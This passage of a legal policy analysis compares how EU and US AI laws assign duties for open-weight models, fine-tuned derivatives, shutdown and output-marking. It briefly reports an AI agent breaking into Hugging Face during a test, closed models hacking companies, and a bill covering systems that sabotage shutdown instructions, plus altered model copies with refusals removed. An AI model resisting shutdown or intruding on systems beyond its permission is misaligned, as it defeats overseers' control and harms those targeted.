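Releasing a model's weights doesn't make testing or risk assessment harder, because the developer can do both before release. It does make incident reporting harder, because the developer has to rely on what users tell it. The duty to protect the weights from theft makes sense during training and testing, but not once anyone can download them.

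### The Code of Practice and weights that nobody can monitor

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, which applies to systemic-risk models, signatories must judge whether their safeguards will withstand fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model. They also commit to protecting the model's weights from theft, but only until they publish or securely delete them.

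The Code suggests several ways to monitor a model after release without access to users' conversations. For example, a developer can search public forums and software repositories for signs of misuse, or collect incident reports and pay people who find flaws. These methods would have found the altered copies of Ergo on Hugging Face, but they would not reveal what someone does with a copy on a private server.

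The Code's main protection therefore has to come before publication. Signatories commit to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, and the Code's examples of safety measures include initially withholding the weights. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days. That is long enough to find an obvious problem, but perhaps not one that takes users months to discover.

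*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Mistral AI, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and all five have released open-weight models. xAI, which published Grok 2's weights, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, and the Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese company.

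Companies that do not sign the Code have the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way. The European Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's and explain any gaps, and it warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signing can also reduce a fine.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained its full powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A recall order could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story carried by KIRO 7, reports that the office was adding 38 staff who would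 monitor companies including DeepSeek.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, during the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn. A Commission spokesman then confirmed that there were more than thirty recipients and said such requests can precede a formal investigation, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

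One set of requests covered safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq reports that the second group alone included more than thirty companies. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen instead gave figures of about ten companies for safety and about twenty for copyright and training data. Her figures fit the Commission's total better.

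Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms received requests, but does not name the Chinese firms. The requests about training summaries concern a duty from which open-source providers were never exempt, so a small developer who assumed that an MIT licence was enough to comply with the law could be in breach. The questions about monitoring are harder for providers of open weights to answer because they have no logs from copies that other people run.

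Open weights make one part of enforcement easier, because the EU can examine an open-weight model without its developer's help, whereas for a closed one it needs at least an account and often the company's cooperation. The EU's Joint Research Centre and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, have been testing Chinese open-weight models, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Politico's. The centre runs them on its own secure computers and did not negotiate special access with the developers. This work is a scientific comparison that also includes American and European models, rather than an investigation under the AI Act.

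The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments in force since July 2026, did not change the exemption in Article 53. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the law as of 27 July and labels passages that the Omnibus changed, marks no change to the exemption. Other parts of the package do affect open-source systems. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. From 2 December 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. Article 2(12) does not exempt prohibited systems, so the ban also applies to those released under open-source licences.

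### Too narrow, or too easy to claim?

Open-source advocates fairly complain that the exemptions remove few obligations. inno3, a French consultancy specialising in open source, calls the exclusion of free and open AI systems "largely formal" because the copyright and training-summary duties remain. Those duties apply to providers of general-purpose models rather than to systems, but the criticism fits models reasonably well. A volunteer project that trained on datasets other people assembled years ago must now describe their contents and deal with rights holders' objections without a legal department. It faces the same maximum fine as a mid-sized company, €15 million.

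The reply to this complaint is that these duties protect people whose work went into the model, and those people have the same interests whether or not the developer gives the model away. Few hobbyists could pay for a training run of 10^23 floating-point operations, so most of the developers concerned have some resources. The complaint shows that the exemption gives little relief, but it doesn't show that the Act singles out open source. On paper, an exempt open-source provider has fewer duties than a closed competitor with a similar model. Above the systemic-risk threshold, open and closed providers have the same duties.

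The complaint is stronger for licences such as Ergo's, where one clause aimed at large hosting firms makes the developer lose the whole exemption. The Act could have given partly open models a partial exemption. Amazon can easily afford the documentation, but a start-up that copied the licence to stop cloud companies from undercutting it would also lose the whole exemption.

The opposite worry is that an exemption gives companies a reason to claim more openness than they offer. Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, without prior approval, though the Commission may check later. Even an honest claim can mislead, because a model can qualify when its developer discloses far less about its training than the Open Source Initiative would require. The public summary fills only part of that gap, since it describes the training sources in broad terms and does not give enough detail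 to rebuild the model.

Calling a model open-source has no legal effect by itself, and the licence conditions exclude many models that companies have described that way. Firms that build on a model can report a false claim to the exemption through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They have a reason to do so, because the provider is withholding documents they need for their own compliance. The exemption's modest size also limits the incentive to cheat, since a company that does so avoids only preparing two sets of documents and perhaps paying a representative's fee.

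## Who answers for a modified copy

Suppose a developer trains a large model and publishes its weights. Someone else fine-tunes a copy and posts the result, and a company builds a customer-service product on that version. If a law requires somebody to test the fine-tuned version for dangerous abilities, who has to do it? The original developer did most of the training but may not know the new version exists, and the people who fine-tuned it know what they changed but may be two students with few resources for testing.

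The deployer, the company with the customer-service product, usually has no duties for the model itself, and SB 1047 gave it none. In the EU, it is the provider of an AI system and has whatever duties apply to that kind of system. The dispute is mainly about how to divide duties for the model between the original developer and the fine-tuner, and lawmakers have mostly based the division on how much computing power the fine-tuner used.

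### Derivatives under SB 1047

In the bill's final text, the California Legislature gave the original developer duties for copies it might never see, which the bill called "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies changed by methods other than fine-tuning, and some fine-tuned copies.

Before releasing a covered model, the developer had to take reasonable care to stop the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". That meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, or a similarly grave harm. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm. It also had to explain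 in its written safety protocol how its tests dealt with later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. In practice, a careful developer would have had to test its model before release by attacking it as a hostile fine-tuner might.

Under SB 1047, a developer's duties to secure a model against intruders, shut it down and report incidents covered only derivatives it still controlled. The bill's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's own release did not cause or materially enable. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an undated plain-language guide to the bill, predicted that judges would ask whether the culprit could have done the same damage without the developer's help.

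The bill treated a fine-tuner as a developer only if it fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a computing cost of more than $10 million. The modified version then counted as a new covered model, and the fine-tuner took on all of a developer's duties, including a protocol before training and a yearly outside audit. A fine-tuner that did not meet both thresholds had no duties under the bill.

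The operation count gave fine-tuners more protection than the more often quoted $10 million figure. At $2 a chip-hour and the chip speed used earlier for the cost of 10^26 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so a company could have spent $30 million on fine-tuning and still had no duties. The $10 million figure mainly protected fine-tuners in case the state agency later lowered the compute threshold.

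Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below either threshold. For example, fine-tuning a model with 500 billion active parameters on one billion tokens of hospital records takes 3 × 10^21 operations, according to the formula for training compute. That is one ten-thousandth of SB 1047's threshold, and it would cost about $4,200.

The bill treated the original developer as the only developer of any modified version below the threshold. The more freedom it gave small fine-tuners, the more the original developer had to anticipate what thousands of strangers might do. The developer couldn't use its licence to shift liability for violations onto users in exchange for access to a model, because the bill voided such terms. One argument for this arrangement is that a company that can spend $100 million on training can afford testers, and that it makes the irreversible decision to release the weights.

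The bill's wording had a gap that neither side made much use of. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning both used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, the hospital's $4,200 version was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. This was probably a drafting error. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version, and the duty to test for later modifications applied to fine-tuning regardless of cost. A court might well have read the definition broadly. Still, the claim that SB 1047 made developers answer for every cheap fine-tune depends more on the bill's evident purpose than on its definition.

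### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, so the European Commission proposed a test in its guidelines. A fine-tuner becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission assumes the change is significant when the fine-tuner uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original.

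Fine-tuning a whole model takes about as much compute per token as the original training, so passing the rule's threshold means training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about five trillion tokens. The Commission accepts that few modifications may be this large now and says the rule is mainly meant for the future.

It chose a fraction because training the same change into a bigger model takes more computation. A light adjustment of a huge model could exceed a fixed number of operations, while a complete overhaul of a small one could fall below it.

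A fine-tuner that crosses the threshold is responsible only for its modification. It must document that modification, and its copyright policy and public training summary cover only the data it added. A fine-tuner outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Any fine-tuner can claim the open-source exemption if it meets the usual conditions.

If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the fine-tuner takes on the systemic-risk duties. A recital of the Act limits a modifier's obligations to the modification, but the guidelines explain this limit only for documentation, copyright and training data. It is hard to see how anyone could test only the modification. A dangerous ability may come from the combination of chemistry texts in the original training data and laboratory manuals used in fine-tuning, and only a test of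 the whole model would find it.

The Commission also provides a fallback threshold for fine-tuners who don't know the original compute and cannot estimate it. For a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For other models, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. These thresholds are usually stricter than a third of the real compute would be, since most systemic-risk models took more than 10^25 operations to train. A fine-tuner can therefore count as a provider only because the original developer kept its compute secret. Published weights reveal how many parameters a model has but not how many tokens it was trained on, so fine-tuners can't work out the original compute from the weights alone.

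### One fine-tune, two answers

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This would take 25 million chip-hours and cost $50 million at $2 an hour. Few fine-tuners use this much compute, but the example is large enough to show how the two rules differ. The table gives the result for two original models, one trained with 4 × 10^25 operations and the other with 2 × 10^26.

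| Who has duties for the fine-tuned version? | Original: 4 × 10^25 | Original: 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Nobody | The fine-tuner, as developer of a new covered model |
| EU guidelines | The fine-tuner, as provider (one third is 1.3 × 10^25) | No new provider (one third is 6.7 × 10^25) |

Under SB 1047, fine-tuning could create a new covered model only from an existing one. The smaller original was never covered, so the fine-tuned copy isn't either. Training and fine-tuning together used 7.6 × 10^25 operations, which is also below the bill's main threshold. In the EU, the fine-tuner has used 90% as much compute as the original developer and becomes the provider of a model with presumed systemic risk.

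With the larger original model, the results under the two rules are reversed. The fine-tuner meets both of SB 1047's tests, so the bill would have made it responsible for the modified copy. The original developer's protocol would still have had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model. Under the EU rule, the fine-tuner has used only 18% of the original compute, so it is not a provider and has no duties for the model. Regulators would depend on the original developer's assessment of how people might modify its model.

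That last result is hard to defend. If the larger model has 500 billion active parameters, $50 million pays for training on 12 trillion more tokens, which is more than enough to create abilities that the original developer never tested for. SB 1047's fixed threshold had the opposite weakness, because it did not cover even a complete rebuilding of a model that started below 10^26 operations. If the original developers had kept their compute secret and the fine-tuner could not estimate it, the EU's fallback would make the fine-tuner a provider in both cases.

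### Later training by the same developer

SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act have no category for derivative models and no separate threshold for fine-tuning. They count the compute a developer later uses to modify a model towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model. A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by calling the last part of its training "fine-tuning". The EU guidelines have a similar effect, since they treat everything a provider does to a model after the main training run begins as work on the same model, even after release.

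Someone other than the original developer who modifies a model using 2 × 10^25 operations should fall outside SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this person used only a fifth of the threshold. Without those words, anyone who spent $4,200 adapting a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations might have become a frontier developer.

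The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act is less precise. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, without specifying that the entity must have used all that compute itself. That is still the natural reading, because the bill counts modifications that "the developer applies". But the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office counts "any subsequent substantial modification" and doesn't specify who makes it. Adding one clause to the revised bill would remove the doubt.

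Neither measure makes the original developer separately responsible for a copy that someone else modifies. But both count making a model available for others to modify as deployment, and both include risks from deployment in their definitions of catastrophic risk. A large developer assessing an open release under either measure should therefore consider what others could turn the model into. The FRONTIER Act also gives releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new risk assessment. A company that sold access to a model and later published its weights might have to assess and disclose the model's risks again.

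### Merges, chains and cheap fine-tunes

Some people combine models without training them, by merging (blending the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them). This works best when the models descend from the same original. Someone might merge a version fine-tuned for medicine with another fine-tuned for programming and get a model that does both reasonably well. Merging takes very little computing, so no compute threshold will cover it.

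SB 1047 defined fine-tuning as exposing a model to additional data. Merging models involves no new data, so it would have counted as another kind of modification, and the result would have been a derivative whatever the merge cost. The original developer would have had to consider merges before release, while the person who merged the models would have had no duties. In the EU, that person is not a provider under the one-third guide, though the Commission could still find that the merge had changed the model significantly.

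Someone who merges models may not know what went into them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that developers rarely disclose in any standard form which other models shaped theirs, for example by generating its training data. So people who later use or modify a model cannot tell where its safety behaviour came from.

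Another weakness is that the thresholds apply to each company separately, even when several companies fine-tune a model in turn. For example, four unrelated companies might each use 10^25 operations to train the previous company's version further. If the original took 4 × 10^25, the model has had as much training since its release as before it. Yet each company used at most a quarter of the original compute, so under the EU's guide none of them is a provider. If the original took 2 × 10^26, the four together passed SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold, but no single company did. All four versions would have remained the first developer's derivatives, even though three other companies had already modified the model before the fourth began. A single company probably could not avoid the thresholds by splitting one project into four parts, and SB 53 expressly adds up the compute from a developer's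 own work.

The most worrying case is a cheap fine-tune that sharply raises a dangerous ability. Suppose somebody spends $4,200 fine-tuning a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations on specialist material, and the result is far better at planning attacks on power grids. SB 1047 would have imposed no duties on the fine-tuner. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care, which probably included trying something similar before release if the material was public and the method well known. If the fine-tuner used secret documents from a grid operator, the developer could hardly have run the same test, and the bill would not have required it to guarantee the outcome.

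SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act would give this fine-tuner no duties, at least on the natural reading of the federal bill. The EU could, because its one-third compute rule is only an indication of whether the change made a significant difference to the model's capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could decide that a $4,200 project had made the fine-tuner the provider of a systemic-risk model. That would put the duty on the person who created the danger, but small fine-tuners could then not rely completely on the one-third rule.

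### Compute, foreseeability, or knowledge and control

Compute thresholds are predictable and spare people who could not afford tests, for fine-tuning as well as original training. Their main weakness in both cases is that they ignore what the training was for. Training on a small set of laboratory protocols may be more dangerous than training on ten trillion tokens of Norwegian newspapers, even though it uses far less compute.

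SB 1047's duty of reasonable care rests on foreseeability, and the Commission uses the same idea to justify the one-third rule. It argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how the systemic risk will change once a modification passes that threshold. This is a sensible reason to make the fine-tuner responsible for very large changes, but a weak basis for choosing one-third, because the Commission offers an expectation about modifications of this size rather than measurements of them. Foreseeability also depends on the kind of change. After what happened to Amazon's Ergo, every developer of open weights should expect somebody to remove a model's refusals.

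A third approach gives duties to whoever knows about a change and can control what happens to the result. The Commission's guidelines already do this a little. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's API, the guidelines treat control of the weights as a possible factor in deciding whether the customer or the developer modified it. Once the weights are public, whoever makes a new version controls it. That person chose the data, can test the result and can decide not to publish it. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card for each release, listing the models that influenced it and how its safety training was done. This would give fine-tuners some of the information they need to take on such a duty.

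This approach is hard to enforce. Somebody who fine-tunes a model to attack a power grid will not file a risk assessment, and the authorities may never learn who they are. In that case, the only duty that can prevent harm is the one the original developer has before release. It is reasonable for the developer to answer for changes that a competent tester could reproduce at modest cost, and SB 1047 came closest to requiring this. It is also reasonable for fine-tuners to answer for dangerous abilities they add on purpose, however little compute they use. Of the rules compared here, only the EU's could apply to them, and only if the Commission departed from its one-third compute guideline.

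## Duties that assume the developer still controls the model

Some laws and bills require a company that has released a model to shut it down, monitor its use or withdraw users' permission to use it. A developer that has published a model's weights can do these things only for the copies it runs itself.

Such a duty can be a minor inconvenience or in effect a ban on open release, depending on whether the law excuses developers from doing what is impossible. Lawmakers can limit the duty to copies the developer controls, apply it only once the developer learns of a problem, or require only what is technically feasible. If a law contains none of these limits, the developer has to hope that regulators and judges will supply one. Few developers want to be the first to test this in court, even though courts are reluctant to punish people for failing to do the impossible.

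### SB 1047's full shutdown

SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which the final text defined as halting training and stopping the model and any derivatives that the developer controlled. This definition did not cover a copy on a stranger's server. Contrary to common belief, the bill the legislature passed did not require a kill switch in downloaded models.

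A company that published its weights and also ran a chatbot on the same model would have needed a way to turn off the chatbot. It would have had to specify in its safety protocol when it would do so, and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines on which a customer trained or ran models, if that customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator could therefore have stopped a downloaded copy running on its cluster, even though the model's developer could not.

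### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast, this was two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year.

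The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

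The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a kill-switch requirement for developers, but the bill's definition depends on whether a company operates a system and sells access to it. A company that only uploads weights to Hugging Face does not operate a system, so the bill would not cover it. A cloud company that earned $500 million in a year from hosting someone else's open-weight model could be covered, and it could comply by switching off its own service.

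Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He is right about companies that only publish weights, but this is less certain for companies that also sell access. Suppose Amazon spent more than $100 million on computing to train Ergo, an open-weight model, and earns $600 million a year from hosting it. The bill would require Amazon to be able to "shut down such technology", and the text does not limit this to the copies Amazon runs. If "technology" means the model wherever it runs, Amazon could not comply, because it cannot shut down copies that others run on their own hardware.

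The narrower reading is better because the other listed steps are things an operator does to a service. But the bill requires a company to notify users of an emergency order only "to the extent practicable", and it attaches no such limit to the shutdown. A government lawyer could argue that the difference was deliberate. The department would have to consider a company's good faith and culpability when setting a penalty, which would help Amazon but not excuse it. Limiting the duty to systems the company controls, as SB 1047 did, would remove the doubt.

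The department would also have to update the bill's definitions every year, taking into account the burden on small businesses and how developers make weights available. These updates could exclude downloaded copies or cover companies that only publish weights. Operators that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would remain exempt. Lieu did not rule out adding open-weight models to an alert system later, but called them a "difficult problem" because people can change a model however they like once it is on the internet.

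### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The July FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model if that activity presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The power would cover frontier developers of any size. The bill counts offering a model for others to copy or modify as deployment, so an order could make a developer take down its download page. The House text also allows orders limited to particular channels of access, so the Secretary could stop a developer from publishing weights while its paid service continued.

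A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the risk was too urgent. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except for constitutional claims.

The bill has no express exception for weights already released. Under one paragraph, an order applies to any model made by changing the original's weights, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. Such changes include fine-tuning, merging and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The order also applies to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. On its own, the paragraph might seem to outlaw thousands of adapted copies at once.

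Under another paragraph, an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and their successors, and anyone else who knows about the order and acts in concert with them in the suspended activity. Federal courts use similar wording for injunctions, which generally do not bind people who act independently. A hospital that downloaded the model a year earlier and runs it on its own computers is not acting in concert with the developer. But if Hugging Face knew about the order and left the developer's own page online, a court might well decide that the order bound it. The order probably would not bind someone who had independently posted another copy.

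On this reading, a developer who takes down its page and stops its hosted service has complied, even though the model remains in circulation. The paragraph on modified models mainly prevents the developer from fine-tuning the model slightly and releasing it again under another name. An express sentence about copies already released would still be worth having, because violating an order could cost $10 million a day and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

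A suspension order might achieve little once people have copied a model widely. The Secretary must lift an order to the extent that the suspended activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that its download page adds almost nothing to the risk once thousands of copies exist elsewhere. The Secretary could answer that an official page still reaches people who would not have found another copy.

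The bill's incident reporting duty is odder, because whether a developer must report an altered copy of its model can depend on the model's licence. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, which includes any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights, within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened. If Ergo were a frontier model, Amazon would arguably have to report each altered copy it learned about on Hugging Face, because Ergo's licence forbids deliberately getting round the safeguards. If DeepSeek released a frontier model under the MIT licence, the same alteration would be authorised, and DeepSeek would have to report it only if it led to some other kind of critical safety incident.

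SB 53 avoids most of this problem by counting an unauthorised modification only if it results in death or injury. The FRONTIER Act does avoid a similar problem in its cybersecurity requirement, which applies only to "nonpublic" weights and so does not require a developer to guard files that anyone can download.

### Hidden marks in generated media

The California AI Transparency Act deals with deepfakes and other synthetic media, and its coverage doesn't depend on training compute. SB 942 created the Act in 2024, and AB 853 extended it in 2025. Its main duties began on 2 August 2026. SB 1000 (chapter 861, statutes of 2026) then rewrote much of the Act, taking effect when it became law on 30 September.

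The Act requires a provider to put a hidden, machine-readable mark, called a latent disclosure, in any image, video or audio that its system creates or alters. Cropping, resizing and other minor changes do not count as alterations, and text needs no mark. The mark records the provider, the system's version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The provider must also offer a free tool for checking whether its system made a particular file.

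Developers can write such a mark into a file's metadata or hide it as a pattern in an image's pixels. Often a separate piece of software adds the mark after the model produces the image. Users can't reach that software when it runs on a company's own servers, but someone who runs a downloaded model can delete it. If the developer has instead trained the pattern into the weights, fine-tuning may remove it.

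The enacted text, as reproduced by the California news organisation CalMatters (2026), requires a mark that is permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only to the extent technically feasible. The most sensible reading is that the publisher of an image model must release it with marking switched on and make the mark as durable as it can, but does not break the law merely because someone else could remove the mark.

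A prosecutor could read the law more strictly and argue that a durable mark is feasible for a company that keeps its weights private, so publishing them is no excuse. If a court agreed, hardly anyone could lawfully publish an image generator's weights in California. It is unclear from the text which reading is correct.

### Why irrevocable licences clashed with the Act

Under the original Act, a provider's contract had to require licensees to keep the system's ability to mark its output. A provider that knew a licensee had removed this ability had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. A company that sells access through an API can do this by closing the customer's account.

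A developer who has released weights under Apache 2.0 has no such option, because this common open-source licence expressly makes its copyright permission irrevocable. The MIT licence does not use the word "irrevocable", but it has no clause that lets the developer end a user's permission if the user removes a mark. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes durable permission as a benefit of open source, since people can build on software without worrying that its author will later withdraw that permission. A developer using Apache 2.0 could not have complied with both the licence and the original Act.

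Revoking someone's licence would not have worked well anyway. Anyone else with a copy could pass the model on under the same licence, so that person could soon get it again.

Developers could have written their own licences with a termination clause, but a ban on removing marks restricts modification and might have disqualified them from the EU's open-source exemption.

### What SB 1000 changed

A coalition that included the code-hosting site GitHub publicly objected to the revocation duty while SB 1000 was before the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) analyses the June version of the bill, which still treated revocation much as the original Act did. The enacted version is different, so criticism based on the summer drafts no longer applies.

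| | Original Act | SB 1000 in June | SB 1000 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Publicly accessible in California, with over one million monthly visitors or users | Publicly accessible in California, any size | Publicly accessible in California, any size |
| When granting a licence | Contract must require marks | Licence terms must require marks | Provider must tell licensees about their legal duties |
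| If the provider knows a licensee has removed the marks | Revoke within 96 hours | Terminate within 72 hours, if the licensee is identifiable | Terminate or send a notice within 72 hours, if the licensee is identifiable |
| Duty to monitor licensees | Not mentioned | Expressly none | Expressly none |

Developers can send a notice instead of terminating a licence, which removes most of the conflict with irrevocable licences. Suppose a small studio publishes an image model under Apache 2.0, and a user reports that a named company has posted a version without the marks. The studio has 72 hours to send the company a notice. The company must then restore the marks or stop using and distributing the model, and tell the studio within 96 hours which it has done. If the company does not reply, or says it has done neither, the studio reports it to California's attorney general. The studio does not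 have to investigate anyone or withdraw any permission. The company's duty to stop comes from the statute and applies whatever the copyright licence allows.

The one-million-user threshold no longer applies. A covered provider is now anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. A student who fine-tunes an image model and posts it on Hugging Face arguably fits that definition. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a month of non-compliance could cost $150,000. Only the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue to collect the penalty.

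SB 1000 lets small providers meet one duty more cheaply by directing users to someone else's checking tool. But that tool must be accessible through the "user interface" of the provider's system, and a file of weights has no user interface. A link on the download page would serve the same purpose, but the text does not say that a link is enough. The definition also covers text-only models. Their publishers have nothing to mark, but they are not expressly exempt from offering a tool that checks for images, which their models do not produce.

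The complaint that AI laws burden ordinary open-source developers fits this Act better than SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because this Act has no compute or revenue threshold to exempt small publishers. Its duties are modest for someone who releases an image model with working marks and a link to a suitable tool, but harder for a volunteer who adapts an older model that never had marks.

Congress could still override part of the Act. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Representative Trahan's office, the June federal draft would have displaced parts of SB 942. The July FRONTIER Act displaces state rules only on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, so it probably wouldn't affect California's marking rules.

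### Sites that host weights

AB 853 added a duty for sites that offer source code or weights for download. From 1 January 2027, these sites may not knowingly make available a generative AI system that does not place the disclosures the Act requires. The duty has no size threshold, so it could apply to a university's download page as well as to Hugging Face.

SB 1000 extended the reach of this duty, without amending it, by removing the threshold that limited the Act to systems with more than a million users. Under that threshold, a site could argue that smaller systems did not have to place any disclosures. That argument no longer works for image, video and audio models. Text-only models should be unaffected, since the Act does not require marks in text.

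Unlike a developer trying to recall a model, a site can comply by taking down the page, but it is hard to decide which pages to take down. The word "knowingly" protects a site that doesn't know a model lacks marks. The site's position is less clear once somebody complains or the publisher writes in the model's description that the marks are gone. The Act also leaves open whether a site may host a model whose publisher relies on the exception for what is not technically feasible.

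A cautious site may therefore make every uploader promise that the marks work, or block Californians from downloading any image models. Either response would affect more models than the legislature needed to reach. The size of the risk is also uncertain, because the Act does not list hosting sites among those who commit a new violation each day.

### California's age-signal law

California made a similar mistake with operating systems. Its Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), enacted in 2025, requires operating-system providers to collect a user's age or birth date during account setup and make an age range available to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this because they control the account systems on their devices. Many versions of Linux, the open-source operating system, come from volunteers or small non-profits and may have no central accounts. According to Slater, the law also appeared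 to make people responsible even if they had only contributed code to somebody else's system.

After open-source organisations and Linux developers objected, legislators revised a follow-up bill, AB 1856. As Slater described it on 11 September, the bill excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. It also clarifies that the rules do not apply to mere software components. Colorado adopted a similar approach.

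AB 1856 exempts people according to their licence, while SB 1000 keeps open-source developers inside the law and adjusts their duties to what they know and can do. A licence test is easier for a volunteer to understand, but it can exempt a large company that has central accounts and could easily provide the signal. It would also have suited the AI Transparency Act badly, because a general exemption would have left out some of the systems that worried legislators most. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, people have used open-source models to make tools for creating fake nude images cheaper and more accessible.

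### Closed services in mind, or a deliberate restriction?

Slater argues that lawmakers too often assume that one company builds a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. Much of the record supports this explanation. The original AI Transparency Act counted "visitors or users" and relied on revoking contracts, which suits an online service with customers. When people pointed out the conflict with open-source licences, legislators added the option of a notice. They would have had little reason to add it if they had wanted to keep open models out of California.

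Removing the million-user threshold also looks more like inattention than hostility. The committee's analysis listed it among "various minor adjustments" and recorded no opposition to the bill in June. The AI Kill Switch Act likewise grew out of concern about closed systems. When Lieu explained in August why it was urgent, he cited closed models that had hacked other companies.

Inattention is only part of the explanation. AB 853's duty on hosting sites expressly covers downloadable weights and code, so its drafters knew they were regulating open distribution. The committee's concern about open-source models and fake nude images makes it plausible that some legislators also wanted to reach small publishers. The FRONTIER Act's drafters considered open weights as well, since they wrote separate rules for modified models and for weights that are not public.

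These provisions are deliberate restrictions, but neither bans open release itself. A site may host any image generator that marks its output, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a closed service on the same grounds as an open one. The evidence that lawmakers set out to target open-source developers is therefore weak, but there is much stronger evidence that they wrote several of these duties without working out how someone who publishes weights could comply.

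## Civil liability for harm done with released weights

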